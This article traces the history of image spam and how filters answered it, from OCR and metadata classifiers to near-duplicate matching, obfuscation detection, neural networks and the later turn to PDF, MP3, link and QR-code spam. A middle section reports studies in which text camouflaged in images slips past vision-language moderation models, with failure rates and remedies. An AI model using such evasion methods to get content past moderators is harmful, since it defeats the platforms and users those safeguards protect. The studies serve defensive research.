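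Some pictures took much longer, so Blapp stopped the OCR after 5 seconds on any one picture and read no more than three pictures per email. These limits help keep slow pictures from overloading the server, but any text beyond them goes unread. Rajabiun, in *High-speed image part recognition*, called the computing power needed for OCR the most pressing problem that image spam raised. He had an interest in making this claim, since he was presenting a faster method from his own company, COMDOM Software. He also reported that many administrators had restricted the pictures their users could receive.

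To reduce computation, Fumera and colleagues proposed a layered filter that runs OCR only when quicker checks, such as lists of known senders, are inconclusive. They also suggested storing the extracted text with a signature of the image, so that the filter would not have to run OCR on an identical copy. Storing signatures could do little against a program like SpamThru, which changed the image for every email.

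FuzzyOcr implemented the layered design with a setting that skipped OCR once an email had enough points from other rules. Linux Today's *Fight Image Spam With FuzzyOCR And SpamAssassin On Debian Lenny* says this setting is meant to keep server load low. If the other rules catch 80.8% of image spam, the figure from Biggio and colleagues' results, OCR has to read only the remaining 19.2%.

A layered filter saves work only on spam. Legitimate emails normally score few points, so the filter still has to run OCR on nearly every picture they contain. It goes without OCR evidence when a case is already clear and spends most of its effort on spam that is hard to detect and on harmless pictures. The false-positive rate on ordinary pictures, which neither experiment measured, is therefore especially important in this design.

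OCR kept this modest role for as long as image spam was common. In *1/2 OT*, a user called klemens (2009) recommended a new SpamAssassin plug-in against a wave of colourful pill advertisements, as a way to catch image spam that had got past every other barrier, but warned that the spammers often changed the text and fonts. FuzzyOcr's page marks the project as unmaintained from June 2009. *A survey and experimental evaluation of image spam filtering techniques* (Roli, 2011), by Biggio's group, describes random changes to evade signatures and obfuscation to evade OCR as ordinary features of image spam.

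### Text that people can read and models cannot

Programs now read clean text in pictures very well, and websites use vision-language models to moderate images. A moderation model has the same task as the spam filter had. It must read whatever people can read, and a sender who disguises the text wants it to fail. (An injected instruction is different in this respect, because it works only if the model takes it in.)

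Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *When Harmful Content Gets Camouflaged*, tested 12 vision-language models on more than 4,500 posts in which a picture contained a hidden word. Objects such as shells, the scene as a whole, or slight differences in brightness formed the word. Several models read all or nearly all of the same words when shown them in black on white as a control. When the scene as a whole formed the word, the best model recognized 2.1% of the words, while people recognized 95.75%.

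Those people knew there was a word to find. Li and colleagues also showed posts to 114 people without telling them about the hidden words, and asked only whether each post was harmful. For words formed by a scene, participants answered correctly 71% of the time on phones and 64% on desktop computers. Hiding the word therefore lost the sender some human readers, as the distorted fonts of 2006 had, but it hindered people far less than it hindered the models.

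A model has to read the text in an image and then judge it, just as earlier filters passed OCR output to a classifier. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured both steps in *Making MLLMs Blind*. They collected 1,700 images with harmful text, keeping only those that at least two of three annotators could read. They asked each model to write out the text and then say whether the image was safe. GPT-5 judged 98.6% of the images safe, Gemini 2.5 Pro 84.5%, and four sizes of the open model Qwen3-VL between 87.7% and 91.9%.

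Most of the images were hard to read because the text was faint, tiny, partly covered or worked into a scene. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted the harmful text from 22.6% of these. In the remaining images, the text was legible but the harmful message was mixed with harmless material, such as a large block of unrelated text. Gemini extracted the message from 64.2% of this second group but judged 83.7% of the group safe, so better text extraction alone would not fix this weakness.

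The same researchers tried two remedies. Asking the largest Qwen3-VL model to examine each image step by step reduced the share of harmful images it passed from 90.4% to 83.2%, but raised its false positive rate from 1.5% to 4.2%. Training a smaller model on half of the collection had a much larger effect. On the other half, the share of harmful images it passed fell from 95.0% to 13.5%, while its false positive rate rose from 1.6% to 8.2%.

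Training improved the model's ability to extract text much less than its ability to classify images. It extracted the harmful text from 34.9% of the images, up from 24.8%. The researchers inferred that it had mostly learned what such images look like. That may be enough to catch familiar disguises, but it gives little assurance that the model will catch new ones, and it would explain why the model also began to flag more harmless images.

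In *When MLLMs Miss What Humans Read*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,076 images, mostly profile photos, from a working moderation system. Senders had hidden web addresses, contact details and slogans in the large shapes of each picture, where people can read them by squinting or stepping back. The researchers scored transcriptions from 0 to 100 by how closely they matched the correct text, using the same kind of letter-by-letter comparison as FuzzyOcr. Six people scored 98.6. Qwen3-VL scored 24.4, Claude Opus 5 22.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro 18.2 and GPT-6 Astra 8.3. The models often answered that the picture contained no text. Because every image used this one disguise, the scores do not measure how often moderation fails in general.

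Peng and colleagues also looked for the point at which the model fails to read hidden text. They trained simple classifiers on the numbers that an open model, Qwen3.5-9B, computes from an image. These classifiers could tell almost perfectly whether an image contained hidden text. They were much worse at identifying the character, though better than chance. This suggests that the model detects hidden text but represents the letters only weakly. Fine detail in the image is a large part of the cause. When the researchers blurred it while keeping the amount of visual input the same, the model's score rose from 29.2 to 67.0.

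Shrinking every picture before the model sees it helped some models but not others. With very small copies, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 18.2 to 44.9, but Claude Opus 5's fell from 22.3 to 11.1. GPT-6 Astra's score stayed below 10 at every size the researchers tried.

Peng and colleagues got better results through training, using two copies of Qwen3.5-9B. One received the original picture, a reduced version and the correct transcription, and the other learned to match the first copy's predictions from the original picture alone. The second copy scored 88.6, up from 26.5. Its score on questions about ordinary documents fell from 95.9 to 93.0, and it also did somewhat worse on a general test of reading text in images. On HC-Bench, other researchers' collection of hidden content, it scored 44.6 out of 100, up from 1.8, after training on 3,489 synthetic pictures with hidden text.

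## Classifying spam images without reading them

Filter makers' second response was to judge whether a picture looked like spam without reading its words. This avoided the computation OCR needed and worked despite the disguises that defeated OCR. The idea predates the 2006 boom in image spam. In *Image analysis for efficient categorization of image-based spam e-mail* (Aradhye, Myers and Herson, 2005), a program found the text laid over a picture, measured that text and the picture's colours, and used the measurements to separate spam from other common kinds of email picture. It did not have to recognize letters, so it could handle many fonts and complex backgrounds. Aradhye and colleagues also used it on outgoing mail, where an employee might leak source code as a screenshot to get past a monitor that read only text.

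### File properties and simple visual features

Dredze, Gevaryahu and Elias-Bachrach (2007), in *Learning Fast Classifiers for Image Spam*, wanted a classifier fast enough for a busy mail server. Many of their features came from the file's size and format, the picture's width and height, and metadata, the technical details that software stores with an image. Pixel-based features included the average colour, the saturation, the edges, and the share of the picture that the most common colours covered. The features listed in *Detecting Image Spam using Visual Features and Near Duplicate Detection* (Mehta, Nangia and colleagues, 2008) total 7,674, of which 7,195 are metadata.

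To choose among them, Dredze and colleagues used mutual information, which measures how much a feature reduces the uncertainty about whether an image is spam. For a feature $F$ and a label $Y$ (spam or ham), it is

$$I(F;Y)=\sum_{f,y}p(f,y)\log_2\frac{p(f,y)}{p(f)\,p(y)}$$

The fraction compares how often a value and a label occur together with how often they would by chance. If the feature is unrelated to the label, every fraction is 1, every logarithm is 0, and the feature provides 0 bits of information about the label. When half the images are spam, a feature that always identifies the label provides 1 bit.

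Take 100 invented images, 50 spam and 50 ham, and suppose that 40 of the spam images and 10 of the ham images are GIFs. Half of all the images are then GIFs, so chance alone would put 25% of the images in each of the four combinations of format and label. The real shares are 40%, 10%, 10% and 40%, which gives

$$2\times0.4\log_2\frac{0.4}{0.25}+2\times0.1\log_2\frac{0.1}{0.25}\approx0.54-0.26=0.28\text{ bits}$$

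| Invented feature | Spam images with it | Ham images with it | Mutual information |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| File is a GIF | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 0.28 bits |
| File has a comment from one drawing program | 5 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0.05 bits |
| File is a GIF, after most spammers change format | 10 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 0 bits |

The drawing program's comment never appears in ham, but it ranks low because it identifies so few spam images. The last row is the same feature as the first after spammers have changed one setting in their software. Mutual information measures how useful a feature was in the collected mail, not how easily the sender could change it.

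Dredze and colleagues tested their classifier on 2,359 ham images and 1,248 spam images from personal mail, and on 2,173 spam images from SpamArchive, the public collection that Fumera's group had also used. These counts exclude duplicates. The classifier labeled 98% of the images correctly when the spam came from personal mail and 89% when it came from SpamArchive. Calling every image ham would have scored 65% and 52%. COMDOM Software, which sold a competing method, credited the work in 2007 slides with cutting the time per image from seconds to 3 or 4 milliseconds.

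With the duplicates kept, accuracy on SpamArchive rose to 97%, because the classifier was tested partly on copies of pictures it had been trained on. A working filter does receive the same pictures repeatedly, so 97% may be a fair estimate of its accuracy on a day's mail. But an exact hash would also catch identical copies, and the 89% measured without duplicates is a better guide to accuracy on new pictures. Even 89% may be too high, since removing exact duplicates leaves behind variants that a spammer made from one template.

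Most of the best features were metadata, so the classifier had learned a good deal about the software that spammers used. COMDOM made this complaint in its slides, saying that the method learned "features of envelopes, not their content" and that its accuracy was achieved under static test conditions. The way the researchers collected the mail may also have raised the accuracy. *Deep Capture* (Kim, Abuadbba and Kim, 2020) reports that the personal spam came from ten accounts over one month, and the personal ham from two accounts over two years. One month's spam could easily come from a few programs that produced similar metadata, which would help explain why the classifier did better on it than on SpamArchive, to which many people had contributed.

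Spammers could change those habits very easily. Rewriting a file's metadata doesn't change the picture on screen, so they would lose no readers, and one change to a program like SpamThru would reach every infected computer that downloaded it. Some senders were already switching from GIF to PNG in November 2006. The filter's owner could retrain it on the new spam, and retraining a fast classifier is also easy, but after every change spam would get through more easily until the filter was retrained.

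Mehta and colleagues made the same objection and chose features that a spammer could not change without altering the look of the picture. Photographs tend to differ in texture from images drawn by software and to have smoother colours. They first shrank every picture to 100 by 100 pixels, which blurs away random dots and makes small shifts matter less. They then measured colour, texture and shape, and trained a support vector machine on the results.

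They reported almost 98% accuracy with a split between training and test data like that of Dredze and colleagues, and called it an improvement of over 6%. The comparison is doubtful because the older classifier had scored 97% when duplicates were included, and they apparently kept duplicates too, since they used all 10,623 readable pictures in their copy of SpamArchive. On the personal spam, the two methods did about equally well. They also put together their own collection of 5,373 ham images, including photographs, logos and wallpapers, and acknowledged that the choice of ham can strongly affect such results.

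Texture is harder to change than metadata, but a spammer could still put the text on a photograph. Mehta and colleagues expected this but argued that designing a completely new image for each mailing was expensive, so any spam image was likely to closely resemble thousands of others.

### Matching copies of known spam

Near-duplicate matching replaces the exact hash with a short numerical description that changes only slightly when a few pixels change, and treats two pictures as copies if their descriptions are close enough. The simplest description is a colour histogram, which lists how much of the picture each colour fills. If a picture is 90% white and 10% black, and a spammer turns 1% of its pixels from white to red, it becomes 89% white, 10% black and 1% red. The differences add up to 2 percentage points, whereas two pictures with no colours in common would differ by 200.

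Cosoi described a version that BitDefender developed in 2006. It counted slightly different colours as the same, because spammers varied them, and it could add up the histograms of a picture that the spammer had cut into pieces. It recognized 98.7% of a few million spam images from the company's own collection, and nearly all the ones it missed were damaged files. Cosoi also reported a false-positive rate of 0.03%, but did not describe the harmless pictures used to measure it. He acknowledged as a weakness that skin has the same colours in a pornographic picture and a holiday snapshot.

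Wang, Josephson and colleagues (2007), in *Filtering image spam with near-duplicate detection*, used harmless pictures to set how similar a new image had to be to known spam to count as a copy. They chose harmless pictures because those change much less over time than spam does. Whenever ordinary filters, spam traps or users identified a spam image, the system compared it with 100,000 harmless ones and measured its distance from the nearest. It then treated any new image closer to the spam image than that distance as a copy. This distance limit was therefore wider for spam images that looked less like harmless pictures.

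The system had three such filters. One used a colour histogram, another a very coarse pattern of light and dark, and the third the directions of the edges in the picture. Each filter coped with some of the spammers' changes better than others. For example, moving the text sideways hardly affects the colours but can change the pattern of light and dark.

For the test, the researchers gathered 1,071 spam images from seven email accounts between December 2006 and February 2007 and sorted them by hand into 178 batches, each made from one template. They gave the system one image from a batch and checked whether it recognized the others. To count false positives, they ran it on 10 million photographs from Flickr.

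| Filter or combination | Spam images recognized | Photographs flagged, out of 10 million |
|---|---:|---:|
| Colours | 84.7% | 8,655 |
| Light and dark | 82.3% | 2,393 |
| Edge directions | 81.6% | 6,360 |
| At least one of the three | 96.1% | 17,336 |
| At least two of the three | 88.9% | 72 |
| All three | 63.6% | 0 |

Requiring two filters to agree cut the false positives to 72 and still recognized more spam than any one filter. The filters rarely made the same mistakes. A photograph that happened to share a spam image's colours seldom shared its layout, while true copies usually resembled the original in several ways. Among the larger groups of images, this combination did worst on a group of 240, recognizing 63.7% of them. The spammers had varied the fonts, text colours and background line colours together in that group.

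The three filters together took less than 50 milliseconds per image on a 3 GHz Pentium 4, about a fifth of the time Blapp's OCR plug-in needed on the same kind of processor. The descriptions took up only 476 bytes for each known spam image, so mail servers could share them quickly.

These results are strong, but two features of the test favored the method. The researchers left out any spam image that arrived alone, which matching could not have caught. Flickr photographs also look little like black text on a white background. Scanned letters, screenshots and company logos, which people do send by email, would have been a harder test. Logos were a particular risk because spammers had begun inserting real ones into their pictures.

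Mehta and colleagues used a more elaborate description. They gave each pixel of the shrunken picture seven numbers for its position, colour and texture, then summarized the picture as a mixture of four bell-shaped clouds of these points. They compared pictures using Jensen–Shannon divergence, a kind of mutual information. Suppose someone picks one of two pictures by tossing a coin, then draws a random point from its summary. The divergence is the number of bits of information the point provides about which picture it came from. It is 0 if the summaries are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. The program merged similar pictures with the same label into clusters and gave each new picture the label of the nearest cluster.

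The researchers tested the clustering on images published by Wang and colleagues. It found 140 clusters for 178 batches and put 24% of the images in the wrong cluster. These errors were less serious than they appear, because some batches looked so alike that sorting them by hand gave fewer than 150 groups. When the researchers made the program find exactly 178 clusters, the error fell below 16%. A filter can also confuse two spam templates without harm, since it blocks both. Their general classifier was still slightly better at telling spam from ham on the same images, and the clustering did poorly in early tests on larger, more mixed collections.

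The method cannot recognize a picture unlike any it has stored. Cosoi thought this tolerable because at the end of 2006 BitDefender was seeing about one new image a day. In a mailing of millions, missing the first few copies does little harm if the description reaches other servers quickly. Webmail companies could catch and share new images quickly because they see a mailing arrive in many accounts at once. Yahoo's patent *Filter for blocking image-based spam* covers a version that compares the shapes of the text in pictures. A spammer could defeat matching by designing more templates, but designing a picture takes more effort than scattering dots over an existing one.

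### Treating the disguise as evidence

Matching dealt with the changes that made each copy different. The disguises that spammers used against OCR were also evidence of spam, because few honest senders have a reason to draw lines through their own text. In *The emerging role of visual pattern recognition in spam filtering*, Roli, Fumera and Pillai proposed detecting the noise in an image instead of the message, and compared this to a guard who notices an intruder because the camouflage looks suspicious.

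They also chose not to simply build better OCR because spammers could use it to get past CAPTCHAs, the tests in which websites ask visitors to type warped characters to prove they are human. By January 2007 they had received spam with similarly distorted letters, and software that could read it could also pass the websites' tests.

The detectors start by turning every pixel black or white, as OCR software commonly does. In clean print the word "stock" then consists of five separate shapes of about the same size. Thin lines in the background colour may cut these into a dozen fragments, and a dark line through the word joins all five into one. Speckles around the letters appear as many tiny extra shapes. In *Image Spam Filtering Using Visual Information*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2007) proposed one measurement for broken or merged characters and another for noise that interferes with them,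 neither of which requires the program to identify the letters.

Biggio and colleagues recommended combining such a detector with OCR. OCR can read clean text, and the detector would catch text distorted enough to stop OCR, so spammers would have difficulty evading both. Filters had already learned to treat garbled words in typed messages as a sign of spam.

The argument is weaker for images than for typed words. Hardly anyone types "V1DE0" by accident, but letters in pictures break and merge for many innocent reasons, and a detector of damaged text can't distinguish a spammer's changes from the effects of a bad scanner. Faxed contracts have speckles and gaps, photographed receipts have uneven lighting, heavy compression blurs small print, and captions on holiday photographs have cluttered backgrounds.

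The detector finds nothing in images with clean text. Phishing emails are the obvious example, and filters still needed OCR for those. Some spammers' tricks, such as adding a strip of random pixels at the bottom of an image, also left the letters intact, so filters need near-duplicate matching to catch them.

The first tests of the idea were small. *Image Spam Filtering by Content Obscuring Detection* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2007) describes its evaluation as preliminary and used the researchers' own collection of spam images, so it could not show how many harmless pictures such a detector would flag. *Image spam filtering using textual and visual information* (Fumera, Roli and Biggio, 2007) also calls its results on broken characters and noise preliminary. A year later, Fumera, Roli and colleagues (2008) added the measurements to an ordinary image classifier and found that they improved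 it in tests on both ham and spam from two collections of real email. The measurements are probably best used this way, as one piece of evidence that other features can outweigh.

### Neural networks and harder tests

Researchers later replaced hand-chosen features with convolutional neural networks, which learn their own features from the pixels. Sharmin, Di Troia and colleagues (2022), in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Image Spam Detection*, trained one that correctly classified about 99% of a standard collection of 920 spam and 810 ham images. They also trained and tested the same design on two artificial collections that earlier researchers had made to be difficult. In one, the researchers had blended spam images with harmless ones, and accuracy fell to 83%. In the other, they had removed the background from the spam and laid the rest over a harmless picture, which kept the text easier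 to read, and accuracy fell to 68%. In 2008, Mehta and colleagues had expected spammers to use much the same technique.

A detector can also fail on ordinary spam that comes from a different source than its training data. Kim and colleagues built a network that reached 81% accuracy when they mixed images from several sources and divided them at random. They then trained it on spam from SpamArchive and ham that was mostly Flickr photographs, and tested it on the personal mail that Dredze and colleagues had collected. Accuracy fell to 36%, worse than random guessing. When they swapped the training and test sets, it was 31%. Such low scores suggest that some signs of spam in one collection were signs of ham in the other. One possible reason is that a network trained with photographs as ham learns to flag anything that looks like a graphic, including the logos and screenshots in ordinary mail.

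The researchers raised accuracy by adding training images. They made new spam by joining the left half of one spam image to the right half of another, and found more ham by searching the web for pictures similar to those they had. The program then scored 85% on the mixed images, and 71% and 73% on the two unfamiliar collections. Because those collections were unbalanced between spam and ham, a program that gave every image the same label could have scored 66% on the first and 87% on the second.

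## From images to PDFs, audio files and links

Image spam fell sharply in the first half of 2007. Symantec's monthly report *The State of Spam* (2007) estimated that it made up nearly 52% of all spam at its peak in January, then averaged 37% in March, 27% in April and 14.5% in June. Other companies' figures started at different levels but fell similarly. Commtouch's went from 30% in the first quarter to under 5% in the third, according to Silicon Republic's *Spam hits all-time high during Q3 2007* (2007). Secure Computing's fell later than most, from about 38% at the start of July to half that within weeks, according to Computerworld New Zealand's *PDF spam ready to take replace declining image spam*.

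Spammers were sending as much spam overall as before and had begun trying other ways to carry their messages. Symantec classed about 65% of email as spam in both May and June.

### Pictures on photo-sharing sites

In March 2007, Kaspersky began to see spam emails that linked to a picture on a free image-hosting site instead of attaching it. Some mail programs loaded the picture automatically. Spammers had already used remote pictures in 2003, but these were on sites where people also shared holiday photographs, so a filter could not simply block every email that linked to those sites.

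IronPort saw this technique grow from almost nothing to about 5% of all spam within weeks, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Image Attachments for Spam Decline*. IronPort's figure for all image spam had fallen from 33% to 20% over two months. Kaspersky judged the technique a failure but did not explain why. One likely reason is that many mail programs still blocked remote pictures, so their users would have seen an empty message.

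### PDFs, first with text and then with pictures

A PDF can store its words as characters, which software can extract directly, or as a picture of a page. Businesses exchange PDFs all the time. In *PDF Spam*, a paper for the filtering company MessageLabs, Johnston (2007) noted that many simple filters let through any email with a PDF attached.

MessageLabs saw the first large mailing of PDF spam in mid-June 2007, though Kaspersky dates the format to May. The PDF looked like a professional investment newsletter and promoted a German stock. IronPort counted more than 5 billion copies in the first few days. Johnston found exactly the same document in every message, so a filter could stop the whole mailing with one hash. Filters could also extract the text without OCR.

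Spammers closed both gaps quickly. Between 17 and 27 June, Symantec saw a second kind of PDF, containing an ordinary stock-spam picture, sent to more than 30 million people. Liston (2007), in *Recent change in Stock-Spam Tactics (PDF and excel)*, presumed that the pictures were meant to defeat programs that extract text from PDFs. The senders had their existing software put its randomized pictures into PDFs. A filter had to unpack the file and then deal with everything that had made image spam difficult. Van Horenbeeck (2007), in *New mutation of PDF spam*, described text so heavily disguised against OCR that it was also much harder for people to read.

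Spammers then used other familiar tricks in PDFs. Some files had damaged internal structures, which Adobe's reader could repair, but stricter analysis programs could not open them. Some had the pitch on the first half-page and then up to 14 pages of filler, partly to mislead statistical filters and partly, Johnston thought, to look like a business report. Others had the extension of a related format, FDF, to get past filters that checked only the extension.

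The new format also gave filters new clues. The randomized pages had sizes such as 6 by 1 inches, which no office printer uses. Van Horenbeeck passed on a tip from a reader who ran every incoming PDF through Ghostscript, a free PDF processor, and treated error messages as a sign of spam. Most of the stock PDFs had a corrupted internal index. But some legitimate software also wrote PDFs that broke Adobe's rules, so the test produced false positives.

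Estimates of how much spam used PDFs varied as widely as they had for images. For early July, Secure Computing put the share at about 4% and Commtouch at 10 to 15%. Symantec reported 2 to 8% for July as a whole, according to SC Magazine's *Symantec says spam attachments up, image spam down*. Sophos recorded a peak of nearly 30% on 7 August. By the end of that month, the share was under 1%, according to Computerworld New Zealand's *PDF spam levels plummet*. Symantec saw the same rise and fall but put the peak at nearly 20%, according to ITWeb's *Spam on the rise* (2007).

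ITWeb (2007) reported the Sophos figure in two ways, saying both that PDFs reached close to 30% of spam and that the campaign raised the total amount of junk mail by 30%. The second claim implies a smaller share. If 30 PDFs arrive on top of every 100 ordinary spam messages, they make up 30/130 of the total, or 23%, which is closer to Symantec's estimate. Most of the peak came from a single promotion, lasting most of a week, of a company called Prime Time Group, so the share was bound to drop when the promotion ended.

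### Spreadsheets and sound

On 22 July, Liston reported that a reader was receiving large numbers of emails with an Excel file attached. The file was laid out much like the first PDFs and also promoted German stocks, so the same group had probably sent both. Kaspersky saw Excel files and compressed archives fail because most people were wary of opening them. Swidler (2007) reports in *1 billion messages not served* that the filtering company Postini saw password-protected attachments as well.

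Spammers turned to audio last, on 17 October 2007, when they began sending MP3 files in which a voice recommended a stock. The files had names like "weddingsong.mp3" or those of famous musicians. Prince (2007), in *MP3 Spam Scam Hits In-boxes*, reported that Commtouch put these emails at 7 to 10% of the world's spam over the first 18 hours, while MessageLabs put them at 1.25%. MessageLabs counted 15 million of them in October, according to Virus Bulletin's *The sound of spam* (2007).

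To make every recording different, the spammers joined spoken fragments in varying orders and at varying speeds. They also kept the files small, which hurt the sound quality, and Kaspersky found the recordings barely listenable. The messages could still reach 147 KB, according to iTnews' *Tenth of junk email now MP3 spam*. They contained only a company name and a few words of praise, which would have fitted into a line of text.

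Filters used OCR to read text in images but had no speech recognition for audio, though they hardly needed it. Joe Stewart, who had analyzed SpamThru, told Prince that blocking every MP3 attachment was easy. The difficulty was letting legitimate ones through, such as voicemail that a telephone service forwards by email. A company that received no voicemail this way could block all MP3s and lose almost no legitimate mail, which was never true of pictures or PDFs.

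In December 2007 Swidler expected spammers to put more of their content into attachments in the coming year, making spam even larger, but they used attachments less and spam became smaller.

### Back to a few words and a link

IBM's researchers used the term URL spam for emails with little more than a link to a page with the pitch. It rose from 60% of spam in the first quarter of 2007 to around 90% in the second quarter of 2008, while image spam fell from around 50% to nearly nothing, according to IT Business (2008). The early 2007 figures total more than 100%, so at least a tenth of that spam must have counted as both, presumably because many pictures came with a link. The rise in link spam therefore came partly from spammers leaving out the picture. The average spam message shrank from more than 10 KB in 2006 to less than 4 KB.

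Graham had predicted spam of this form in 2002, but it was still hard to filter. A very short message gives a statistical filter few words to weigh, so its classification depends mostly on the address.

Spammers adapted their links to evade filters, as they had done with images. In mid-2006, more than half of spam links stayed online for over a month. By the end of 2008, more than 97% lasted a week or less, according to IBM's *X-Force 2008 Trend & Risk Report* (2009). In March 2008, spammers also began placing links to harmless, long-registered .com sites next to their own links, much as they had put innocent text around images.

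Spammers also hosted pages on well-known sites or linked to them, to take advantage of those sites' reputation. A filter could not block Yahoo or a large news site outright, just as it could not block every picture. IBM's *X-Force 2009 Trend and Risk Report* (2010) lists the ten domains that appeared most often in spam each month. Well-known sites took 8 of the 60 places in the first half of 2008 and 40 of the 60 in the second half of 2009.

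### Why spammers gave up on pictures

Most filter makers credited their own products. Kaspersky wrote in *Spam evolution* (2007) that developers had become good at filtering pictures by spring 2007, and that this was probably the main reason for the decline. Marshal, another email security company, saw its figure for image spam fall from 40% to 15.6% by late May, but called better filters only a possible cause, according to Salek (2007) in *The end of image spam*. These companies had an interest in the explanation and did not support it with catch rates from before and after the decline.

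The spammers' next moves are better evidence that filters had been stopping their pictures. They moved pictures to websites, where a filter that examined attachments would not find them, and then put the same kind of picture inside PDFs. Putting the pictures in another kind of file would have made little sense if they had merely stopped persuading people.

Message size explains less. Symantec found that 84% of image spam was between 10 and 50 KB, while most spam in the winter of 2007–08 was between 2 and 5 KB, according to Help Net Security's *Spam statistics*. Taking 30 KB and 3.5 KB as typical, an infected computer with a limited connection could send eight or nine messages with links in the time it took to send one with a picture. But pictures were just as large in 2006, when their use was growing fast, and the first formats to replace them were large too. The MP3 files were larger than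 the pictures.

Speed became more valuable later. In August 2007, Kaspersky saw spammers cut the time for a mass mailing from about two days to between 15 and 30 minutes, which helps them reach people before filters learn to recognize the message. By then, image spam had already fallen to around 10% in Symantec's count. The size of images may well have helped keep them from coming back, but the need for speed grew too late to explain their decline.

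The best evidence that size mattered at all comes from the shutdown of McColo, a Californian web host from which spammers controlled infected computers around the world. After it went offline on 11 November 2008, spam in IBM's traps fell to about a quarter of its previous level. Within days the remaining spammers stopped sending pictures and switched to plain text and links. IBM suggested that they wanted to send as many messages as possible with their reduced capacity, or that pictures took too much work to organize in a hurry. Apart from the drop in volume, IBM saw little change in the first few days. If the shutdown had simply cut off the networks that sent pictures from their controllers, the mix should have changed at once.

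PDF spam may have failed because recipients were reluctant to open attachments. ITWeb quoted a Sophos distributor who pointed out that a PDF did not show in the preview pane, that Adobe's reader was slow to start, and that people soon learned not to bother opening them. BitDefender (2007) gave a similar explanation for a decline in PDF spam on 24 July, two weeks before PDF spam reached its peak. This reluctance cannot explain the decline of image spam, because the pictures appeared as soon as someone opened the email.

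Liston had expected the same thing, but then he looked at the prices of stocks promoted in the few PDFs left in his mailbox. The promotions seemed to move prices as much as earlier text and image spam had. His sample was tiny and he called his earlier work unscientific, but his is the only one of these accounts that checked whether people acted on the PDFs. Kaspersky instead said that PDF spam ended because filters were soon able to detect it. The available evidence doesn't show which mattered more.

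### The regulator and the returns on stock spam

Spammers had used most of the new picture techniques to promote stocks, so anything that made stock promotion less profitable could also have reduced image spam. The SEC's trading suspensions of 8 March 2007 stopped spammers for ten trading days from selling any shares they still held in the 35 companies. The SEC (2007) later credited its campaign with a large drop in complaints about spam and published the monthly numbers. The table compares those numbers with Symantec's figures for image spam, including those reported by SC Magazine and ITWeb and the May figure from Symantec's June edition.

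| Month | Complaints to the SEC | Image spam as a share of all spam |
|---|---:|---:|
| December 2006 | 221,036 | – |
| January 2007 | 163,522 | nearly 52% (peak) |
| February | 166,741 | – |
| March | 127,465 | 37% |
| April | 111,382 | 27% |
| May | 88,236 | 16% |
| June | 69,967 | 14.5% |
| July | 86,759 | 8% |
| August | 84,222 | about 10% |

Complaints fell by a quarter between December and February, before the suspensions, and by another 58% by June, so the SEC may have sped up a decline that was already under way. But people complain about the spam they see, so a better filter lowers the number of complaints, and both columns of the table, even if spammers send just as much.

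Hu, McInish and Zeng (2009), in *The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 and stock spam emails*, tested the effect on a public archive of 41,135 stock spam emails. The archive received an average of 51.1 a day before the suspensions and 7.6 a day afterwards. The researchers concluded that the crackdown had worked, but their yearly totals suggest that most of the drop came earlier. The archive received only 1,533 emails in the first eight months of 2007, when the old rate would have produced more than 3,000 by 7 March. The researchers sorted the emails by their wording, so the archive may also have missed pitches sent as images. They acknowledged that changes in the archive could have affected their results.

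Their price data support the SEC's case better. Before the suspensions, a promoted stock gained 1.3% more than the market on the day with the most spam, and trading volume rose by 260%. After the suspensions, a promoted stock lost 1.2% against the market on that day, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and volume did not rise significantly. The second period covers less than six months and an average of about seven companies a month, so a moderate effect could have gone undetected.

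Other observers disagreed about whether stock spam had declined. Marshal reported in June that it had dropped from 50% of spam in February to 5%, but Sophos still counted 25% and saw little change (Prince, 2007, *Has Pump-and-Dump Spam Been Dumped?*). Graham Cluley of Sophos called the suspensions "a minor inconvenience" and said that spammers had moved to stocks outside the SEC's reach. The German stocks in the first PDFs fit that account. Doug Bowers of Symantec, whose company's report the SEC had cited, told Kiplinger's (*Stock-Scam Crackdown*) that the suspensions were one of several likely causes of the decline.

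Lower returns would lead promoters to send less stock spam in every format, while better picture filters would lead them to switch formats. Promoters switched repeatedly. The largest PDF campaign and the MP3 campaign promoted stocks five and seven months after the suspensions, respectively, and Kaspersky saw financial spam increase again by autumn. Better filters are therefore the best explanation for the move away from pictures. The suspensions may have reduced the amount of stock spam, but the counts cannot show by how much, because filters were improving at the same time.

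### Three returns

Image spam returned in October 2008, briefly reaching 13.5% of spam in IBM's weekly counts, and stopped after the McColo shutdown. A second wave began in March 2009. At the end of April, images made up more than 20% of spam for a few days and averaged 13% over a week. IBM found nothing technically new in the images and expected most filters to block them with stored fingerprints. It wondered whether forgotten infected computers were still sending old material. MP3 spam, in which a voice read out a pharmacy's web address, also returned for two days that December and made up 0.15% of all spam.

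Image spam returned for a third time on 5 December 2013, when IBM began to see large mailings of pictures advertising medical products. For almost five years before that, image spam had never passed 10% in a week. The mailings continued nearly every day until 16 December and resumed on 23 December. Below each picture was the usual block of unrelated text, now very faint and often from Wikipedia. Oddly, the spammers had stopped varying the image file, the defence their predecessors used most. They kept sending the identical file for six days on average, so a filter with a simple list of hashes could have blocked it from the second copy on. The web domains behind the pictures lasted 3.7 days on average, whereas IBM was used to seeing spammers change them within hours or even minutes.

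IBM guessed that the spammers expected filters to be unprepared after such a long break. There was some reason to expect this. FuzzyOcr had gone without a maintainer since 2009, and a filter that catches nothing for years still uses computing time and produces false positives. But IBM did not report how many of the pictures got through. Alternatively, the senders may have been beginners, or may not have cared about losing most of their messages when each cost almost nothing to send.

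### QR codes

Phishers now use pictures to hide a link instead of a sales pitch. A QR code is a square pattern of dark and light cells that encodes a short text, usually a web address. The email shows the code in place of a link and asks the recipient to scan it with a phone, for example to keep an account open. A filter that checks typed text and links has no link to check. The page opens on the phone, which is often outside the protection of the employer's network.

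People could read image spam, but they can't read a QR code by eye, so they need a phone to find out where it leads. This makes them easier to deceive, but it also helps the filter, because the message must now be machine-readable, which disguised letters never had to be. QR codes include spare data that lets a decoder repair damage to between about 7% and 30% of the code, depending on the level its maker chose. A phisher can therefore cover part of the pattern with a logo or roughen its edges, but the attack fails if the victim's phone can't decode the result. A filter can run an equally good decoder and recover the exact address, without the misread letters that OCR produced.

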